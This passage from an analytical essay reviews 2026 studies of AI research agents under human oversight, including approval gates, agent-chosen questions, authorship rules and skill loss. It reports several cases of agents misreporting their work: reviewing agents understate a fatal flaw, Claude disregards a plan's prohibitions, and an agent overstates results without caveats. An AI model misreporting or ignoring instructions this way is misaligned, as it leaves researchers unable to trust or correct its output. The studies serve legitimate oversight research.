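The historical registers fit the prediction, but the other three datasets don't follow the predicted order. The registers also stand out by only a few runs. Without gates, 22 of 25 register studies failed, compared with 16 of 25 on UK Biobank. By Fisher's exact test, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

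The reviewers assigned each failed study to its most serious fault.

| Main fault | Without gates or fixed code | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Question not feasible with the data | 17 | 4 |
| Data processing or code | 1 | 1 |
| Identification | 15 | 5 |
| Invented references or facts | 21 | 3 |
| Text that doesn't match the results | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 72 | 16 |

Invented facts and mismatched text, which a careful reader can often catch, account for 33 of the 56 failures avoided. Identification failures, which take more judgement to spot, fell by two thirds, a smaller drop than for the other common types.

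Zhu and colleagues interpret the low counts in the data processing row as confirmation that fixed code is reliable, but the version in which Claude wrote the code also had only one such failure. Studies with coding errors may be counted in other rows, since each study appears only once, or the reviewers may have missed the errors.

### The insurance study

One gated run asked whether China's New Rural Cooperative Medical Scheme reduced inflammation, as measured by a protein in the blood. It compared rural residents, who could join the scheme, with urban residents before and after the 2006 rollout. This design assumes that inflammation would have followed parallel trends in both groups without the scheme. Nobody can observe that directly, but the assumption is hard to believe if the trends already differed before 2006.

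The question passed the first gate. Fixed code then tested the earlier trends and found a deviation of four standard errors. Claude's reviewing agents reported the deviation but understated it, and early drafts presented analyses of smaller samples as possible repairs. After several rounds of review, the agents treated the deviation as a reason not to publish. The human lead researcher then rejected the study at the publication gate.

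Fixed code found the flaw, and a person refused to approve the study. The identification gate evidently didn't stop the study, because the agents went on to write several drafts. If the code had halted the study as soon as the test failed, the agents wouldn't have written those drafts, and the researcher could have decided then whether a different comparison group was worth trying.

### Gates and fixed code separately

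The main experiment changed the gates and the code together. In the remaining 80 runs, Zhu and colleagues varied them separately on the nutrition and retirement surveys, with 20 runs for each combination.

| | Gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% failed (4 runs) | 35% failed (7 runs) |
| Code written by Claude | 45% failed (9 runs) | 70% failed (14 runs) |

The evidence that fixed code reduces failures is stronger than the evidence that gates do. Across both rows, 13 of 40 gated runs failed, compared with 21 of 40 ungated runs, a difference that chance could produce about one time in ten. Across both columns, 11 of 40 runs with fixed code failed, compared with 23 of 40 without it, a difference that chance would produce about one time in a hundred.

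Removing both the gates and the fixed code added 50 percentage points of failures, 10 more than the sum of removing only the gates (15) and only the fixed code (25). Zhu and colleagues cautiously suggest that the two features are complementary, meaning that each makes the other more useful. In percentage points, the table suggests the opposite. Gates prevented 25 points of failures when Claude wrote the code but only 15 when the code was fixed, so each feature partly made up for the absence of the other. As a proportion of failures, though, gates did slightly better with fixed code (a 43% reduction compared with 36%). The 10-point difference amounts to two runs, so the experiment can't settle whether the features are complementary.

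These results also allow a rough estimate of how much human work the gates require. With fixed code, the gates prevented 15 failures per 100 studies and required up to 300 human decisions, or up to 20 per failure prevented. If each decision took 15 minutes, preventing one failure would take up to five hours. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the decisions actually took.

### Better work or withheld work?

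Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success when the lead researcher refused to publish a flawed study, because the gate had contained the failure. The version without the gate had no option to refuse publication, so the same study would have counted as a failure. By this measure, a gate that rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero.

The reviewers' separate judgements give an idea of how much this matters.

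| Criterion | Ungated studies that met it | Gated studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 37% | 83% |
| Credible identification | 31% | 65% |
| Text consistent with results | 29% | 78% |

Among the 100 gated studies, 35 failed on identification alone, yet only 16 counted as failures. At least 19 therefore had designs that the reviewers did not find credible but were not counted as failures. The gates probably rejected many of them. Others may have dropped their causal claims, as a study of urban employee insurance and outpatient care did. People tended to join that insurance scheme when they retired, and poor health can lead to retirement, so insurance might not explain why they used more care. The final manuscript described only an association.

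If every study that failed a criterion had counted as a failure, the gated failure rate would have been at least 35%. So at most 37 points of the 56-point drop come from better work, and at least 19 come from withholding studies or toning down their claims. Keeping false claims from being published is valuable, but withholding studies leaves the researcher with fewer finished ones. The paper doesn't report how many studies were rejected. If the gates rejected exactly those 19 studies, 16 of the 81 released would be faulty, or 20%, still far below 72%.

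The number of sound studies probably rose as well. Based on the totals, between 26 and 65 gated studies met all three criteria, compared with 28 ungated ones. Most faulty ungated studies failed several criteria at once, and if the same was true of the gated group, the number is closer to 65.

Rejections also weaken the blinding. Nobody told the reviewers which version produced a study, but a record that ends with a refusal to publish can only have come from the gated version.

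### Who decided at the gates

Zhu and colleagues call the gates human throughout, but they also mention prompts for the gates and write that "gate-specific approval agents" ran only in the gated version, which suggests that a language model took some part in the approvals. In their appendix, they write that a "human PI" (principal investigator, or lead researcher) rejected the insurance study, but they don't identify the PI there, say how many people held the role, or explain what the approval agents did.

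An earlier paper on the system, *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), describes a version with two gates, in which a human researcher chose one question per run and could ask for new candidates if none was good enough. People therefore probably made the decisions in the later experiment too, but its results can't separate the effect of their judgement from that of any advice the approval agents gave. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* argues that projects often cite a human in the loop as a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies, what information they see or how anyone tracks their accuracy. That criticism applies here, since the 140 gated runs involved up to 420 gate decisions and nobody measured how many were right.

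### How much attention a gate deserves

Zhu and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing a researcher's attention between a gate and general oversight of the project. In one block of work, such as designing the analysis, an agent produces $n$ candidates and keeps the best. Their quality follows a Fréchet distribution, which statisticians often use for the largest of many random values. A higher shape parameter $\chi$ means the candidates are closer in quality, and a higher scale parameter $\theta$ means they are better overall. Zhu and colleagues expect $\theta$ to be high on tasks that resemble the model's training data.

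The researcher gives a share $\lambda$ of the available attention to the gate and $1-\lambda$ to general oversight. The productivity of attention is $\psi_A$ at the gate and $\psi_Z$ in general oversight. The quality of the block is then

$$Q = \tilde{Q} \cdot e^{\psi_Z(1-\lambda)} \cdot \exp\left(-\chi n e^{-\psi_A\lambda}\right).$$

Here $\tilde{Q}$ is the quality before any oversight, the middle factor is the benefit of general oversight, and the last factor is the loss from having to coordinate many candidates, which attention at the gate reduces. To find the best share, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to $\lambda$:

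$$\frac{d \ln Q}{d\lambda} = -\psi_Z + \chi n \psi_A e^{-\psi_A\lambda}.$$

This is zero when $e^{-\psi_A\lambda} = \psi_Z/(\chi n \psi_A)$, so the best share is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{\psi_A}\ln\left(\frac{\chi n \psi_A}{\psi_Z}\right).$$

With $\chi = 2$, $n = 5$ and $\psi_A = \psi_Z = 3$, this gives $\frac{1}{3}\ln 10 \approx 0.77$, so the gate should get about three quarters of the attention. If instead the agent produces a single candidate and the gate is less productive ($\chi = 2$, $n = 1$, $\psi_A = 1$, $\psi_Z = 3$), the formula gives $\ln(2/3) \approx -0.41$. A share can't be negative, so there should be no gate. The gate should also be dropped in any other case where $\chi n \psi_A \leq \psi_Z$. A result above 1 means the gate should get all the attention.

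The scale $\theta$ does not appear in the formula, because it changes only $\tilde{Q}$. Under this model, an unfamiliar dataset is therefore no reason to shift attention towards the gate. Zhu and colleagues still predict a larger benefit on unfamiliar data, because more of the ungated studies there fall below the minimum acceptable quality, so the same improvement can raise more of them to that minimum. If $\theta$ is low enough, however, the studies fall short with or without a gate.

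The experiment doesn't test the formula, since Zhu and colleagues did not estimate $\chi$, $\psi_A$ or $\psi_Z$. Much of the case for gates comes from the assumed form of the loss. With the first example's numbers, removing the gate would divide quality by about 800. The assumption also makes candidates of similar quality harder to coordinate, although a poor choice among near-equals should do little harm.

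The advice to pay more attention when there are more candidates has better support. In the first example, doubling $n$ to 10 raises the gate's share from 0.77 to almost 1. Zhu and Wang give a reason that doesn't depend on the formula. With dozens of candidate questions, as with repeated runs, researchers can easily report only the best result. Their question gate records every candidate, but this helps only if the researcher reports how many there were.

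### Five stages of a clinical analysis

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, September 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's work with a correct analysis, which the economics reviewers did not have. The researchers gave Claude the data behind a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In 27 runs, Claude either proposed questions, wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, or carried out a plan that the researchers supplied. They compared its results with those of the original study's code.

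| Stage | What was reliable | What needed an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | Clinically important (4.2 out of 5) | Novelty (3.0); some questions needed data that didn't exist |
| Analysis plan | All nine plans chose suitable methods | Vague wording, such as a variable that "may be used" |
| Data preparation | Mostly right when the plan stated who to include | Seven of nine runs with Claude's own plan left out 184 of 5,978 eyes |
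| Statistical analysis | Median times to each outcome were nearly identical in all 17 completed runs | The model formula, its assumptions and the measure of its accuracy |
| Reporting | Claude copied numbers correctly in nearly every run | Two of 17 narratives had clinically meaningful errors |

In at least six of those seven runs, Claude dropped the 184 eyes by using a strict inequality, such as "more than" instead of "at least". Nothing crashed, and the remaining sample looked normal. Giving Claude a plan with exact limits fixed the problem in seven of the eight runs that finished.

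The same plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of a formula, along with the reason. Claude included the number anyway in every run that adopted the plan's data structure. In four of the eight completed runs, the estimated effect of initial eyesight was 12–15% too low. Claude followed the plan's requests better than its prohibitions, like the agents that gradually broke prohibitions during long debugging sessions.

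Another error inflated concordance, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order (0.5 is no better than guessing). In one run, the code cut the follow-up period into too many intervals, which raised concordance from the correct 0.749 to 0.867. A researcher who looked only at the results could have taken this for an improvement.

The two best of the nine plans led to the worst analyses. In one of these, Claude excluded the injection count in writing but included it in the formula. Nine plans are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a researcher who has checked the plan still has to check the code against it. Rerunning the analysis wouldn't have helped much, because Claude often made the same mistake in every repetition.

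Experts can do some of their work when they write the instruction. Claude never tested the statistical assumptions in the original runs, even though the published analysis violated one of them. When Wu and colleagues told it to run diagnostic tests, it did so in 17 of 18 runs.

This study used one dataset, which people had already cleaned, and, like the economics experiment, a model that newer ones have surpassed. It still casts doubt on the economics results for data processing. Reviewers could easily judge a study that lost 3% of its sample to be feasible and consistent if they had no correct sample size to compare it with, so Zhu and colleagues' 16% probably leaves out some errors of this kind.

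### Early gates, late gates or both

Zhu and colleagues switched all three gates on or off together, so their experiment can't show which gate prevented the most errors. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (*AutoResearchClaw*, 2026) compared different placements of human intervention. Their system takes a machine-learning topic from idea to paper in 23 stages. They ran it on ten topics with seven patterns of intervention and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

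| Where the interventions came | Valid papers | Accepted papers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Three early stages: literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Three late stages: analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Literature, experiment design and final quality check | 10 | 5 | 5.0 |
| All six early and late stages above | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |
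| Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 3 | 4.9 |
| All 23 stages | 10 | 5 | 5.2 |

Early and late interventions fixed different problems. On one topic, an early intervention cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60, which the system had time to run. Late interventions kept the conclusions from going beyond the evidence, but they couldn't supply results the experiment hadn't produced.

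In a topic on cross-validation, a family of methods for estimating how well a model will perform on new data, the experiment itself needed a human decision. Without intervention, the system compared eight methods and reported zero error for all of them. The zeros passed an automatic check because they matched the logs. An expert asked whether the methods produced different outcomes at all, and the revised experiment gave a usable comparison.

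The interventions were scripted, so the experiment tests whether good advice helps at a given point, not whether a researcher working live would think of it there. The experiment is also small, and the difference between seven accepted papers and five could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result with 23 approvals to noise from routine approvals, although the 23 also covered the six useful stages. A more obvious problem for a live researcher would be that attention tends to fade over a long series of approvals.

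### Where to put the checkpoints

All this evidence favours a few gates at decisions that much of the later work depends on, with automatic checks before them. In the fine-tuning project, that could look like this:

| Point in the project | Automatic check | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent designs the experiment | List the available data, models and computing time | Is this question worth answering, and can the benchmark answer it? |
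| Before the full runs | Confirm in a small trial that the methods give different results | Is the comparison fair, and does the code match the plan? |
| Before anyone relies on the result | Confirm that every method has 1,000 scored questions | Does the evidence support the claim, or should the lab drop it? |

The list of available resources may prevent more wasted work than the human decision that follows it. Before the researcher had chosen anything, Zhu and Wang's question-writing agent produced 69 feasible questions out of 79 (87%) when it had an inventory and statistical profile of the dataset, but only 34 out of 82 (41%) without them.

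HLER has no gate for reading code because fixed code runs the analysis. If the agent writes the analysis code, the project needs one, and the researcher should read the code before the full run. Wu and colleagues' results show what to check: who or what the code includes, which variables it leaves out, and whether the formula matches the plan. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome, and warns that a rejection may come too late if the agent keeps working while it waits for an answer.

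The need for human judgement also depends on how much the researcher has already decided. *VALG* (2026), a system for research on machine-learning theory, has experts choose the research perspective and the exact theorem to prove. Specialised agents then review the proof against explicit criteria. By the same reasoning, a researcher should personally choose the range over which the agent tunes each method, but could let software check that the agent covered it.

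A system can adjust where it pauses for human review. Liu and colleagues' system can pause when it is uncertain, and it learns to pause more often at stages where the researcher frequently overrules it. It doesn't pause at stages with high approval rates. This could save a lot of time, but as with permission prompts, a high approval rate may only mean that the researcher has stopped reading carefully.

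A lab can test its gates on old projects with known flaws. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a procedure for agents in business that would suit this purpose. It selects the cheapest form of oversight that meets a reliability target, then tests it on cases not used in making the choice. The lab should count rejected projects separately from sound ones. It should also include some sound projects in the test to see how many the gates reject by mistake.

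## Whether the human steps can be delegated too

A lab that tests its gates on old projects could run the same test with a model making the decisions. If the model stopped more flawed projects than the researcher did, without rejecting more sound ones, the lab would have a good reason to delegate the decision. The lab might still keep a human in that role for reasons unrelated to performance.

| Reason to keep a step human | In the fine-tuning project | What would remove the reason |
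|---|---|---|
| The agent does it worse | The researcher notices the unfair learning rate and the agent doesn't | A model that notices at least as reliably |
| Someone must answer for the result | A named person corrects the ranking if it is wrong and bears the consequences | Institutions that can hold an agent to account |
| People need to understand the result | The lab can explain why LoRA is hard to beat and use the explanation elsewhere | A decision that people can do without the understanding |

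Better models weaken only the first reason. An agent that never made a mistake would still have no reputation or job to lose, and the lab still wouldn't know why LoRA wins until someone there had worked through the explanation. But neither reason requires a person to do everything. A lead researcher, for example, is already accountable for experiments that assistants ran.

For some narrow checks, the first reason no longer applies. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, and GPT-6 Astra found most of the false claims in coding reports. It is less clear whether agents can handle broader judgements. In the insurance study, Claude's reviewing agents at first understated the flaw that later proved fatal to the paper.

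### Agents that choose the question

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026) reports five studies in which an agent chose its own question. Four agents took part in each.

| Agent | Model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Management agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | Starts the work, resumes it after interruptions and passes on the review, but gives no research advice |
| Research agent | GPT-6.1 Sol | Chooses the question, carries out the study and writes the paper |
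| Critic | GPT-6 Astra | Criticises the five best candidate questions once, without seeing how the research agent ranked them |
| Reviewer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reruns the study and reviews the first draft |

The research agent writes down its first three ideas and marks them as obvious. It then lists at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, looks for problems outside computer science that each one could help with, and writes at least twelve more questions. It revises or discards a question if the answer follows from the definitions, if the study doesn't need the new technology, or if no public data could confirm the answer. After the critic responds, the agent picks the question with the highest total of its own scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

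This took 33 to 72 minutes per study. One study examined whether yearly satellite data can be used to screen for changes in tree cover across the United States. The critic changed how the agent compared or measured things in all five studies, but it never changed which question the agent chose.

During the runs, Fujimura only approved the instructions, entered an access key and opened a terminal. Most of the human influence came earlier, over 13 development runs in which he revised the instructions. In the tenth run, the instructions set the field to computer science, and the agent chose to study caches, which store data for quick reuse. For the next run, Fujimura removed the field and suggested looking for societal problems that open data could help solve. Fourteen of the 15 candidate questions then concerned such problems, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of PFAS, a group of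 long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the suggestion may not explain the whole shift. Fujimura still influenced the choice of topic, but only through a sentence or two of the instructions.

The agents also tended to make similar choices. Four of the five final studies used the same kind of satellite data, although no run had access to the others. If a field relied on copies of one model to generate its research questions, it might end up with many versions of the same study.

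### How the papers were judged

The reviewer reproduced the numbers in all five first drafts and asked for major revisions to four of them, mainly because of how the results were interpreted. In one study, shuffled satellite data changed the results about as much as the real data did, but the research agent reported the improvement in its abstract without the caveat its own plan required. The agent then rewrote the main result, stating that the study had not established an improvement. The reviewer caught another model's overstatement without human help, but nobody measured what the reviewer missed.

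Two models from other companies then reviewed each final paper twice, for ten reviews each.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score (out of 10) | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Good enough for a workshop | 10 yes | 3 yes, 7 borderline |
| Good enough for a leading conference | 4 borderline, 6 no | 10 no |
| Correctness (out of 5) | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty (out of 5) | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The workshop standard is modest, since the prompt described a workshop that accepts about 70% of submissions. When Fujimura published the results, no human had evaluated the papers, and nobody had calibrated the models' scores against human decisions. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the model rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can choose a question and finish the study, but weak evidence that the question was worth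 asking.

Fujimura set the direction and left the specific question to the agent, whereas scientists who use ChatGPT tend to do the reverse. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked the model what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

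Delegating idea generation can also create more evaluation work. In *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 54 researchers were each given one of three levels of control over agents that develop research proposals. Generating ideas felt easy, especially with the least control, but the quality was mixed, and participants reported spending more effort on verifying the ideas. When medical researchers used AutoDiscovery, a system from the research institute Ai2, some of its hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little clinical sense until experts added context. The system in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) can select its own hypotheses, but its developers still consider a scientist's direction especially valuable for that choice.

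### One system, with and without a researcher

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can work with a researcher or alone. The system comes from Sakana AI, which also created The AI Scientist.

In the first mode, a development version helped produce a paper on error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without the usual backward pass of error signals. The researchers chose the topic and benchmarks and wrote rules for what counted as a valid method, including a ban on reintroducing the backward pass under another name. Within those rules, the system proposed and ran the experiments. It found a way to extend error diffusion from two categories to many, and the extended method reached 96.7% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

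The researchers then checked the code, the figures and every reference. They removed citations that didn't support the text and added the missing original work on error diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page. They also added statistical tests and changed the claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to "performs on par with". They deleted only about 11% of the draft's words before submission, but the deleted text included a false conclusion. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk, with one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject.

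In the second mode, the system worked on Doc-to-LoRA, a method that turns a document into a LoRA correction so that a model can answer questions about it without rereading it. Long documents produce several corrections, and merging them all can mix up the facts. People supplied the original paper, its code and a fixed test. The agents discovered that the merge should depend on the question, which raised accuracy to 90.8%. Two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%, while other approaches stayed at or below 51.7%. Making the merge depend on the question is a more structural idea than Prolific's loop found without help, but the test was artificial and only required finding a four-digit number in a long text.

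The two modes can't be compared fairly, because Lange and colleagues used them on different topics and only the paper with human involvement went through peer review. They had an AI reviewer score other papers that the system wrote alone, and papers written with newer models tended to score higher. But the reviewer used o4-mini, a model from April 2025, and Lange and colleagues treat its scores only as a proxy. The false claim of superiority in the error diffusion draft is a good reason to keep a person, or at least a much stronger reviewer, at the evaluation step for now.

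### Ten thousand agents and one problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in a finite time. At a singularity, the fluid's speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the question had been open for roughly 90 years. An internal system produced the proof, which comes with a version in Lean. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 agents and 88 hours.

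Nobody could have run the five-step cycle with each of those agents, because even a person awake for all 88 hours would have had about 32 seconds per agent. The agents had to direct and check one another, and Lean could check the proof.

People still chose the question, however, because Navier–Stokes had been on the list of Millennium Prize Problems since 2000, and the problem had a fixed target. The result shows that agents can take over nearly all the evaluation and redirection when a machine can check the final answer. It is little evidence that they could do the same in a study whose conclusion depends on whether it is fair to compare rural and urban residents.

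How much the agents discovered without human ideas is also disputed. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

### If AI were better at all of it

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) assumes that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. It argues that people should still lead research, because one indispensable aim of research is a lasting human understanding of the world, shared across a community and used for human ends.

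They use "understanding" to mean that people can explain a claim, challenge it, reject it if necessary, and keep the skills to do so without depending on one AI system. No single person has to understand everything, but people must collectively hold that understanding and pass it on.

They turn this into a test with two conditions for delegating a task:

- *Human understanding.* The scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and will keep the skills to do so.
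- *Human direction.* Accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

The table applies the test to a task that passes and one that fails.

| | Screening papers for a systematic review | Deciding what a study's results mean |
|---|---|---|
| Human understanding | Pass: most of the understanding comes from combining the studies, which the researchers still do | Fail: the researchers would have only the AI's word for the conclusion |
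| Human direction | Pass, if the researchers set the question and the criteria for including a paper | Fail: no accountable person would have decided what the findings mean |

The screening example assumes a well-organised literature and researchers who already know how to screen papers. Heidari and Mohseni want beginners to do this kind of work themselves until they are competent. Their conclusion about interpretation doesn't rule out asking an AI for alternative readings, though they advise researchers to form their own first.

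The test can also have different outcomes for the same activity. A mathematician who has Lean check their own proof already understands it, so they lose no understanding by delegating the check. But when AI writes the proof, Lean can establish that the result holds without anyone knowing why. Heidari and Mohseni call such a result "verified", and call it "understood" only if people can also explain, defend and contest it. By that standard, the Navier–Stokes proof was verified on the day it appeared, but mathematicians still had to work out its ideas. Papers would label AI-found results as verified or understood, and say when an argument relies on one that nobody yet understands.

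### The cost of waiting to understand

The hardest objection to keeping humans in the loop is that if research run entirely by AI could cure a disease years sooner, people would die while scientists insisted on understanding each step.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test doesn't prevent anyone from using a treatment that works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding it. An AI could find a drug, trials could show that it is safe and effective, and patients could take it while researchers investigated the mechanism. In exceptional cases, Heidari and Mohseni would also let AI do the research without human understanding, though people would still choose the goals. The affected public or its representatives would have to decide democratically to allow this, the researchers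 would have to disclose it, and the results would have to get priority for later study.

This answers the objection better for finished treatments than for the research that leads to them. A democratic decision may take months, which is a long time in an emergency. Many delays will also look too small to qualify as exceptional until someone adds them up. Heidari and Mohseni concede that a cost remains, because money spent on explaining a result that already works can't go towards finding a new one.

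Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on why understanding matters. Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons. The practical one is that people who understand a system can notice when it fails. They accept that this reason would carry less weight if people could independently confirm that AI was reliable and shared their aims. The other two are that understanding is valuable in itself and that a society can't govern what it doesn't understand. Better models don't weaken those two reasons, but a reader who cares only about cures may not find them persuasive.

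If an AI could predict perfectly which research the public would choose, human direction might also seem unnecessary, since the AI could make the choice itself. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election whose outcome a computer knows in advance. Announcing the winner wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. This is a good argument against replacing human direction entirely, but scientists and funders now choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. An AI that collected the public's views and proposed an agenda could improve on that, and Heidari and Mohseni would welcome one as long as people could reject its proposals.

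In practice, nobody can observe whether a researcher chose a question or just accepted the one an AI ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni therefore ask for a named person who can give reasons for the choice and has the authority to refuse. Their own paper shows that the distinction can be hard to draw, since Heidari wrote the thesis and the first draft without AI but discloses that the wording of the two-part test came from Claude.

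### What scientists say they would hand over

For Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, the institute interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. It grouped what they needed in order to trust an agent into five dimensions:

- validation: can the researcher check the work?
- privacy: does the agent protect sensitive information?
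- objectivity: can the researcher recognise bias, such as a search that returns only supporting studies?
- accountability: who verifies the findings and stands behind them?
- transparency: can the researcher see how the agent reached its answer?

Many participants would gladly hand over processing large datasets, programming, documenting procedures and repetitive administration. Several still checked AI answers against the original publications. An early-career biologist limited their own AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach later.

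Scientists in an Ai2 study disagreed about where to limit AI's role in research. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist refused to use AI for research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. These views conflict less than they seem to, since they concern different tasks. Participants disagreed more clearly about safeguards. Some wanted stronger protection for sensitive data, while a political scientist worried that limits on what AI may discuss would obstruct research on political violence. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about using it to review other people's unpublished work. Participants were also split between excitement about faster progress and deep concern about what would be left for human scientists.

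These answers mix all three reasons for keeping a step human. Better agents might remove much of the worry about bias and subtle errors, but not the biologist's wish to learn skills worth teaching. The interviews can't show how common any view is. The 17 participants all worked in the United States and came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. They discussed their expectations of future agents as well as tools they had used. Ai2, which develops such tools, describes the study as exploratory.

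### Who answers for the paper

The argument over authorship mostly concerns accountability. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that an agent can't be an author, however much of the work it does, because nobody can hold it morally responsible. Its human users have a duty to oversee it, disclose what it contributed, and answer questions about the research. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) adds that science relies on reputation and sanctions to keep people careful, and that neither affects an agent.

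Conferences have started to write their own rules. Agents4Science 2025 went furthest toward accepting AI authors by requiring an AI as the primary author. It accepted a paper from the project behind *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, in which agents attempted four research ideas and failed at three. The conference was an experiment, and crediting an AI as first author doesn't add anyone whom readers can hold responsible.

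STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has kept people as authors but now checks their understanding of the work they submit. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. An author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

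Unlike a signature, the video tests understanding as well as accountability. It is also easier to enforce than a ban on AI, because a viewer can judge the explanation without knowing how the authors wrote the paper. However, an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, and Heidari and Mohseni recommend oral defences for doctoral students for similar reasons.

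### What people learn when AI does the work

Researchers who can explain a paper when an AI agent did the work may have learned how by doing the work themselves on earlier papers. Whether the next generation develops the same ability depends partly on what people learn when AI does the work.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Shen and Tamkin randomly chose who could use an AI assistant that could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

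| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the tasks | about 23 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |

The difference in time could easily be due to chance, but a difference in scores this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the gap was widest on the debugging questions. That is a problem for the five-step cycle, because researchers need debugging skills to evaluate an agent's code. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's advantage to running into errors and resolving them alone.

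How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin sorted participants into six patterns of use. In the three where people stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking for explanations, average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, which included handing over the whole task, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. People who let the AI write the code and then made sure they understood it had the highest average. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result because each group was small and participants chose their own pattern, so more curious people may have both asked more questions and learned more.

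The experiment covers less than an hour of learning, with an assistant based on GPT-4o, which is now old. Participants were told to work as fast as they could. A doctoral student who spends four years directing agents might lose more, or learn other things, such as how to design a comparison. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, warns that nobody has shown that AI erodes learning across the population. Usage records show what people produce with AI but not what they could do without it, while controlled studies cover only narrow groups. Fan proposes linking the two by testing consenting users independently and varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

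A lab can do something similar on a small scale. In the fine-tuning project, a new student could tune LoRA by hand before directing agents to tune the variants, then try to find a planted error in an agent's script without help. A student who can't find it isn't ready to evaluate the agents' work alone.
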